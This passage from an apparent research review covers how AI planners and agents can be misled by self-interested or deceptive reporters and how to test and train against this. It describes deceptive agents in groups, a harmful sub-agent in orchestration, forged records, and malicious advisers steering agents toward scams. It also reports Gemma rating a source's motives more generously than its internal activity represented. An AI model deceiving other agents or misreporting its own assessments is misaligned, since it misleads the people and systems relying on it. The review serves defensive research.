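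When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did. It rated his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower, and also gave a lower rating to his wish to harm. The ratings from four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, differed from people's in the same directions on all three motives.

A model might internally attribute bad motives to a source but have learned not to mention them. To check, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to estimate from Gemma's internal activity how strongly it represented each motive. For self-interest and the wish to harm, these estimates didn't differ significantly from its ratings, so there was no sign that Gemma attributed these motives to the doctor more strongly than it reported. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the estimates, so Gemma apparently rated the doctor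 as more virtuous than it internally represented.

The researchers also asked Gemma an open-ended question about why an employee in a similar story had acted. A wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared as a motive in at most 1 percent of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers. When the story mentioned that the employee had a grudge, this motive appeared in 55 to 93 percent of Gemma's answers.

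Guessing too generously about a source can lead a planner to trust it too much. In the supplier example, a planner that mistakes a manager with a λ of 0.2 for one with a λ of 0.8 will give a paid recommendation 92 percent credence instead of 52 percent. The grudge result suggests that showing the model the team's pay plan along with the forecast would be an easy precaution. Asking the model whether it has identified any reason to doubt North will probably help less, because it may not have identified one.

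It is less clear how far the finding applies to sales forecasts. Reporting fraud is admirable, and a model may be generous to people who do it without being equally generous to a sales team. When the employee in the second story kept quiet, Gemma was less generous than people were, naming self-interest in every answer, compared with 81 percent of people's answers. People's guesses don't show whether Gemma was accurate, since the characters are fictional and may have had any motive. A planner that has North's past forecasts and sales should rely on those before its own impression of North's character.

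### False reports in a group of agents

Several other studies test whether models believe false reports, but the models have no information about what the source would gain by misleading them. These studies therefore don't test whether models discount reports from a source with a known motive to mislead.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents 120 stories about an object that moves from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents exchanged accounts and discussed them for three rounds. The researchers ran every story twice with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5), once with honest agents and once with one deceptive agent that had seen the final move.

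At least three of the other four agents reached the right answer in 72.5 percent of runs when every agent was honest, but in only 14.17 percent when one was a deceiver. About half of the failures ended with a majority for the false answer, and the rest ended with no agreement. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest groups and worst in the deceived ones, so a planner can't use a model's skill at combining honest reports to predict how it will handle a false one.

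Part of this drop probably reflects lost evidence rather than gullibility, because the deceiver was a key witness and its false account replaced a true one. But the other agents also adopted the false account more readily than the matching true one, and kept repeating it after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the wrong answer but did not help them find the right one.

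*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Groups of agents played a game in which those who cooperated received 4 if enough players cooperated and nothing otherwise, while those who played safe always received 2. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. The honest agents' choices tended to follow the altered record. But the altered record also determined everyone's payoff, so it was sensible to believe it.

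### Who delivers the report

A planner may also weigh a report by a label unrelated to its truth. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators, models that divide a job among sub-agents and decide whose advice to act on. One of four sub-agents had a harmful goal. The researchers could change each sub-agent's name, strength or model family as shown to the orchestrator without changing the underlying model.

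Swapping the labels that showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response. In runs where another sub-agent's evidence contradicted that response, orchestrators still acted on it 72.0 percent of the time, averaged over 16 systems, with a range of 48 to 100 percent. Such runs were rare, however. Mao and colleagues recorded a sub-agent keeping its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs. Another language model scored the runs, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample.

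The labels gave the orchestrator no information about motive. A label such as "frontier model" is at most a clue to competence, and a shared model family does not indicate even competence. A familiar agent name should therefore not make the planner in the sales firm trust a report more.

Whether models accept a report also depends on how it reaches them. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions from a set of files that included a forged record. Models accepted the false report in 102 of 120 cases when it came from a sub-agent they had sent to search the files, compared with 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a fellow agent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time from a fellow agent but accepted the same content from their own sub-agent.

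The strong model also lost much of its protection when a weaker model read the files for it. In one test with the coding tool Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the false answer once in 180 attempts when it read the files itself, 75 times when the smaller Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back, and never when a second copy of Opus 5 read them. But in the coding tool Codex, a different forgery fooled the lead model in 172 of 180 attempts even though it read the files itself.

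Wang and Mannby also compared 18 models and found that those that best resisted another agent's unsupported claims tended to be the most easily misled by forged documents (correlation −0.76). GPT-5.5, for example, accepted 1 percent of unsupported claims and 99 percent of forged documents. A planner that passes a test of resisting other agents' unsupported claims may therefore still accept a forged document.

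Nobody in these tests had a commission at stake, but the results matter for a planner whose reporters do. If the planner runs North's agent as a sub-agent, it receives North's forecast through the channel that models trust most, as if it had looked up the figure itself. The planner's records should label the forecast as the North team's claim and state what the team earns if the planner believes it.

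## How a planner can be trained and tested

A planner with a good record may still be easy to mislead, because its reporters may not yet have worked out how it uses their reports. Four measurements together show how well it handles misreporting.

The *truth gap* is how much the planner loses when reporters pursue their own interests, compared with the best decisions it could make with all their information. The *adaptation gain* is the most a reporter can gain by learning how the planner works and choosing its report accordingly. The *distrust loss* is how much the planner loses, compared with those same best decisions, when every reporter is honest but the planner doesn't fully trust them. *Transfer* means repeating these measurements with incentives that weren't used in developing the planner.

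The adaptation gain has a standard definition in research on auctions. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, hold the other bids fixed and calculate

payoff from the bidder's best possible bid − payoff from the truthful bid.

They call the average over many cases the *expected ex post regret*. It is zero only if the auction is strategyproof.

In the earlier example, North wanted 200 units too many, and the midpoint of its demand could be anywhere from 600 to 1,400. For that example, the table shows how far each rule's average miss exceeds the unavoidable 100 units. It also shows the adaptation gain, which is how many units closer North can bring production to the amount it wants.

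| Planner's rule | Truth gap | Adaptation gain | Distrust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what North reports | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Subtract 200 from the report | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Ignore North and make 1,000 | 117 | 0 | 117 |
| Add 200 to the report, up to a limit of 1,200 | 67 | 0 | 67 |

Nobody can manipulate a planner that ignores North, so it gets a perfect score for adaptation gain. It also has the largest distrust loss, because it discards honest reports. A developer who tested only for manipulation would choose this planner. The last rule, the binding promise from the section on biased reports, also prevents manipulation, but with a little over half the distrust loss.

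Subtracting 200 units doubles what North can gain by misreporting, because an honest North now gets 400 units fewer than it wants. The rule also works badly when North's incentives change. If North's forecast set its target and North lowered the forecast by 200 units, the planner would subtract another 200 and underestimate demand by 400 units on average.

### Good and bad advice in agent tasks

Robinson and colleagues measured how advice changes an agent's success at three kinds of task. In web navigation, the agent had to find a safe download of a video game among sites that carried viruses. In online commerce, it had to pick the best deal from several listings and avoid a scam. In code merging, it had to choose which of four proposed changes safely fixed a security flaw. The researchers took the websites and listings from real ones, including scams.

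Six models played the agent: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and was instructed either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. The agent was told only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser.

| Environment | No advice | Bad advice | Good advice |
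|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online commerce (10 tasks) | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Bad advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

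With only 24 tasks, the results for single models are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75 percent to zero in web navigation, but that environment has only four tasks, so each is worth 25 points. The average gives those four tasks as much weight as the ten in each other environment. Counting every task equally would still give a fall of about 38 points, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the weighting.

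The researchers also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (works against the task) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.473 for bad advice and 0.537 for good advice, and every model's average was negative for bad advice and positive for good advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge advice but trust the adviser too readily. That is plausible, but the averages don't show how often a model followed advice it had rated below zero, which would be more direct evidence.

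### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues built a *vigilance harness*, a program that controls how advice reaches the model's decision. It requires no training. At each step, it makes three separate queries:

1. One reads the advice and extracts the recommended action.
2. Another values that action without seeing the advice. Call this value *v*.
3. A third chooses an action without seeing the advice or the value.

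The harness keeps an estimate, λ, of the probability that the adviser is helpful. (In the rational model of vigilance described earlier, λ meant the weight a speaker gives to the listener's payoff.) It first turns *v* into the likelihood of such advice from a helpful adviser:

*h* = (1 + *v*)/2.

The likelihood from a malicious adviser is 1 − *h*. Bayes' rule then gives a revised probability that the adviser is helpful:

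*p* = *h*λ / [*h*λ + (1 − *h*)(1 − λ)].

The harness moves only part of the way to this figure, and it moves further when the value is far from zero:

new λ = λ + α|*v*|(*p* − λ).

Robinson and colleagues set α to 0.5. Finally, the harness gives τ (tau) points to the model's own choice and λ points to the advised action. The researchers set τ to the model's success rate without advice. If the two actions differ, the harness takes the one with more points, so it follows the adviser only when λ is larger than τ.

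Suppose North's manager advises the planner to switch suppliers, but the planner itself would choose to stay. λ starts at 0.5, τ is 0.7, and the planner values switching at −0.6. Then *h* and *p* are both 0.2. The new λ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.41. This is less than τ, so the planner stays with its current supplier.

If the planner instead values switching at 0.6, λ rises only to 0.59, and the planner still rejects the advice. When λ starts at 0.5, the first update always raises or lowers it by *v*²/4. With a τ of 0.7, the planner would follow its first piece of contrary advice only if it valued the action above 0.89, but good advice in online commerce had an average value of 0.645.

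Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with simply warning the agent that a recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and telling it to follow the recommendation only if it seemed correct.

| Protection | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

Under bad advice, the harness raised success rates by 36.4 points and the warning raised them by 18.1. Under good advice, the harness lowered them by 17.2 points and the warning lowered them by 15.6. The harness protects better against bad advice, but its success rates are close to the 71.2 percent that the models achieved with no adviser. In effect, it nearly ignores the adviser, so it has much the same weakness as the planner that always makes 1,000 units.

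Changing τ changes this balance. At 0.2, success under bad advice fell to 1.4 percent, because the first update can't take λ below 0.25 and so the harness initially follows any advice, however bad. At 0.5, the harness follows contrary advice on the first decision whenever the model values the action above zero. In online commerce and code merging, a τ of 0.5 gave an average success rate of 57 percent under bad advice and 97 percent under good advice, compared with 65 and 78 percent when τ matched the model's skill. Robinson and colleagues recommend matching τ to skill, which gave the best balance across all three environments. But that result depends on the four web tasks, where models gave even good actions an average value of only 0.049.

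The harness also relies on the model being able to estimate an action's value without the adviser's help. In a test with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the warning protected them better than the harness did. A sales planner has the more basic problem of missing information. An agent can read a shop listing for itself, but if North recommends extra stock because of a phone call with a customer, the planner can't value that advice without knowing about the call. The harness never uses outcomes to update λ, but a planner that later sees actual sales should use them to judge North.

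### A proposed test for the sales planner

This proposed test combines methods from several studies and has no results yet. A simulator draws the midpoint of each region's demand, shows it only to that region's reporter, and later draws actual demand within 200 units of it. The simulator stores what each reporter knew and reported, what the planner decided, and what happened.

Keeping these records separate can show what caused a bad result. In a coordination game by Liu and colleagues, five agents succeeded if at least three cooperated, but the simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices. With four of the five reversed, groups succeeded 12 percent of the time. Their original choices would have succeeded 78 percent of the time, so the reversals caused most of the failures. When the reporters are AIs, the simulator should also record their forecasts before it reveals the pay plan, as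 Zhou and colleagues did when they tested scoring schemes on agents.

**Incentives that switch direction.** The same market should appear under several pay plans, with changes partway through a run.

| What North's forecast decides | North's interest | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, with a commission on sales | Report high | Development and final test |
| North's sales target | Report low | Development and final test |
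| Nothing | None | Development and final test |
| Both stock and target | Depends on the size of the bonus | Final test only |

The last row tests whether what the planner has learned transfers to a different incentive. North's most profitable forecast there falls as the target bonus rises, so a planner can't get this case right by learning that sales teams always inflate their forecasts. The simulator should reveal the pay plan in only half of the runs, to test whether the planner can infer a motive as well as use one it already knows.

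When a report is a single number, the simulator can model a reporter that adapts to the planner by trying every forecast from 400 to 2,000 units in steps of 10 and recording which one earns North the most. This takes 161 trials for each market, or more if the planner's answers vary at random.

A weak search for profitable lies would make the planner look safer than it is. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined auctions designed by neural networks. In one system, raising the number of search steps from 100 to 2,000 increased the measured gain from lying 33-fold. In another, using a different system's search settings increased it 28-fold. The tester should therefore keep strengthening the search until the measured gain stops rising.

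No search can cover every possible written argument, so the test also needs a language-model reporter trained against the planner. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable method, which trains the sender (here, the reporter) by reinforcement learning while the receiver (the planner) stays fixed. This reporter's gain is a lower bound on what misreporting can gain, since a better-trained reporter might gain more.

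As a control, North should report the truth in some runs while keeping the same pay plan. The test should also vary the support for a claim. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages, which only express disagreement, from evidence messages, which add relevant information. A good planner would respond much more if North provided signed orders for 300 more units than if it only insisted that it needed them.

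Some reporters should also be able to leave evidence out. In *Verification Required* (2026), a tournament between AI senders and receivers, a disclosure rule largely stopped one sender from inventing facts, but that sender then revealed only the favourable ones. Models that did well as senders also tended to do poorly as receivers, so persuasive skill is a bad reason to choose a model as the planner.

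**A fixed statistical rule.** The planner should compete with a simple formula such as

production = *a* + *b* × North's forecast,

with *a* and *b* estimated from past quarters under the same pay plan, so that the formula corrects any steady exaggeration. Liu and colleagues compared their models with three fixed rules, one of which gave more weight to agents whose earlier reports had matched the outcome. A language model that can't beat such a rule adds nothing to the forecast. Its advantage should appear when the evidence is in writing or the pay plan is new, because the formula has no data for those cases.

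The simulator can run thousands of quarters with little compute. For a planner with perfect information, the average miss would have a standard error of about 12 units over 24 quarters and about 2 units over a thousand.

### Teaching a model when to change its mind

A planner trained only to resist persuasion may ignore everyone. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both. Two small models debated trivia questions, and the researchers generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. Training made the higher-scoring reply more likely than the lower-scoring one. The training examples included equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and cases where it should give way.

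The table shows the results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Training | Right after bad persuasion | Right after good persuasion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion left it nearly unable to accept corrections. It didn't help against bad persuasion on this test either, possibly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. Balanced training also made a team's accuracy depend less on which model spoke first. When the large model debated a smaller one on commonsense questions, which were not part of the training, the speaking order changed the team's accuracy by 5.3 points before balanced training and by 0.8 points after it.

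Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller trained model decided whether to switch answers. The model compared how likely each answer was based on its own knowledge, and the other speaker's confidence made no significant difference. This works for trivia, where the model may have learned something about the answer in training. It would help a sales planner much less, because the planner's training contains no information about whether North's demand is 900 or 1,100 units this quarter.

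Results also vary between models. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of persuasion. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6 percent robustness and Mistral-7B rose from 35.7 to 79.3 percent, but Llama models stayed below 14 percent even after training on their own failures.

### Separating pressure from evidence

In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) designed questions in which the same disagreement can be either evidence or pressure. The model sees clues about a hidden fact, each with a known strength, and then a user disagrees with its answer. The model should take the disagreement into account if the user is reliable, but not if the user is right only half the time.

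The main method runs the model twice, once with the full prompt and once with the pressure removed but the evidence kept. It then copies the part of the model's internal activity that determines its answer from the neutral run into the pressured one. In the table, *resist* is how often the model kept its original answer under pressure, and *update* is how often it correctly changed its answer when it had good evidence.

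| Method | Resist | Update |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning only to resist | 100% | 1% |
| Two runs, with internal activity copied | 100% | 100% |
| One run, with a small trained add-on | 73% | 97% |

The perfect score needed no training, but someone had to write the neutral prompt. A planner with a neutral prompt could use the answer from that run, so the result is more useful as evidence of where pressure acts inside the model than as a method. Yang and Yeung present it as an upper bound. The one-run version is closer to something a firm could use, but they tested it on only 50 cases. They leave it to future work to train the model itself to follow the rule without an add-on. All their models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

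A planner could use this approach to remove North's pleading from a proposal while keeping the signed orders. It couldn't separate evidence from self-interest in a bare forecast of 1,200 units, because the single number reflects both. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the method is harder to apply when the two are entangled.

### Training against reporters that learn

Reinforcement learning could train a planner directly on its results. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses a method called GRPO to teach agents to protect the interests of the person they represent. GRPO samples several responses to the same situation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a sales planner tries four production levels for the same set of reports and misses demand by 50, 100, 150 and 300 units. The average miss is 150, so training would make the first two choices more likely and the last one less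 likely.

The other party in *Loyal Agents* is a language model that doesn't learn. *Towards Strategic Persuasion* does the opposite, training the sender but not the receiver. Neither study trains both sides, so neither shows what happens when a planner and its reporters keep adapting to each other.

Theory suggests that such training may never stabilise. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies the cheap-talk problem with an adviser that learns from its payoffs and a decision-maker that always responds optimally. If the two want the same thing, the adviser learns to send informative messages. If their interests differ, no stable outcome exists and their behaviour cycles. The messages in these cycles are still highly informative, and payoffs are higher than in any equilibrium of the ordinary game. But a real planner would have to discover each change in the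 adviser's behaviour before it could respond.

Developers could reasonably alternate between training the reporters and training the planner. They would train the reporters against a fixed planner until the reporters' gains level off, then train the planner against a mixture of new reporters, older versions and honest ones. Including older versions should keep the planner able to handle them, and including honest reporters penalises it for discounting every report. Because the planner and reporters may cycle through the same strategies, the developers should test many saved versions of the planner, not just the last.

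### Learned rules that keep reporters honest

Developers can train the decision rule so that parties gain nothing by misreporting, rather than train the planner to detect false reports. Dütting and colleagues did this for auctions with RegretNet, which uses one neural network to decide who gets each item and another to decide what each bidder pays. Training raises the seller's revenue while pushing bidders' gain from lying towards zero. Each training step includes a search for every bidder's most profitable lie. For two bidders and three items, RegretNet found an auction in about 9 hours, while an older method took 69 hours and left bidders more to gain by lying.

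RegretNet makes lying less profitable but doesn't guarantee honesty, and the re-examination by You and colleagues shows that the kind of search it uses can miss profitable lies. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) guarantees that no lie is profitable. Its network gives each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids, then picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their own bid. A false bid can't change the menu, so it can't get the bidder a better option. Two bidders could still choose the same item, so GemNet adjusts the prices after training to prevent this. Its revenue was slightly lower than RegretNet's.

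*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) extends exact guarantees to a neural network that must accept or reject jobs as they arrive. Each owner reports what the job is worth, how long it takes and what resources it needs. The network is designed so that reporting a higher value never lowers a job's chance of being accepted, and reporting greater needs never raises it. The owner of an accepted job pays the lowest value at which the network would have accepted it.

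Suppose West has a three-week job worth $30,000, and the network would accept any three-week job worth at least $22,000. West pays $22,000 whether it claims $30,000 or $50,000. If it claims the job takes four weeks, the price can only stay the same or rise. If it claims two weeks, it runs out of time before finishing the job. West therefore does best by reporting truthfully whatever the network has learned, though a badly trained network may waste resources.

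In simulations with four interacting resources, the network achieved 97.8 percent of an upper bound on the total value of completed jobs. A simpler linear rule achieved 93.8 percent, and accepting jobs in order of arrival achieved 89.0 percent. The researchers designed this case to be one that a linear rule can't represent. On some simpler problems, the linear rule was competitive with the network.

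The network can also learn by copying another planner's decisions. Copying a hand-written rule reached 97.5 percent in 261 seconds, while reinforcement learning took about six and a half hours. The planner it copies doesn't have to be strategyproof, because only the finished network makes decisions and sets prices. In principle, a firm could use a language model to supply the examples and still keep the guarantee, though Dehghan and colleagues didn't test this.

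These guarantees cover reports of what a reporter wants and needs, and they assume that the charges matter to whoever writes the report. They would help the planner divide engineers among the three regions, but they wouldn't make North's demand forecast honest. The forecast is a claim about the market, so the planner still has to check it against sales.
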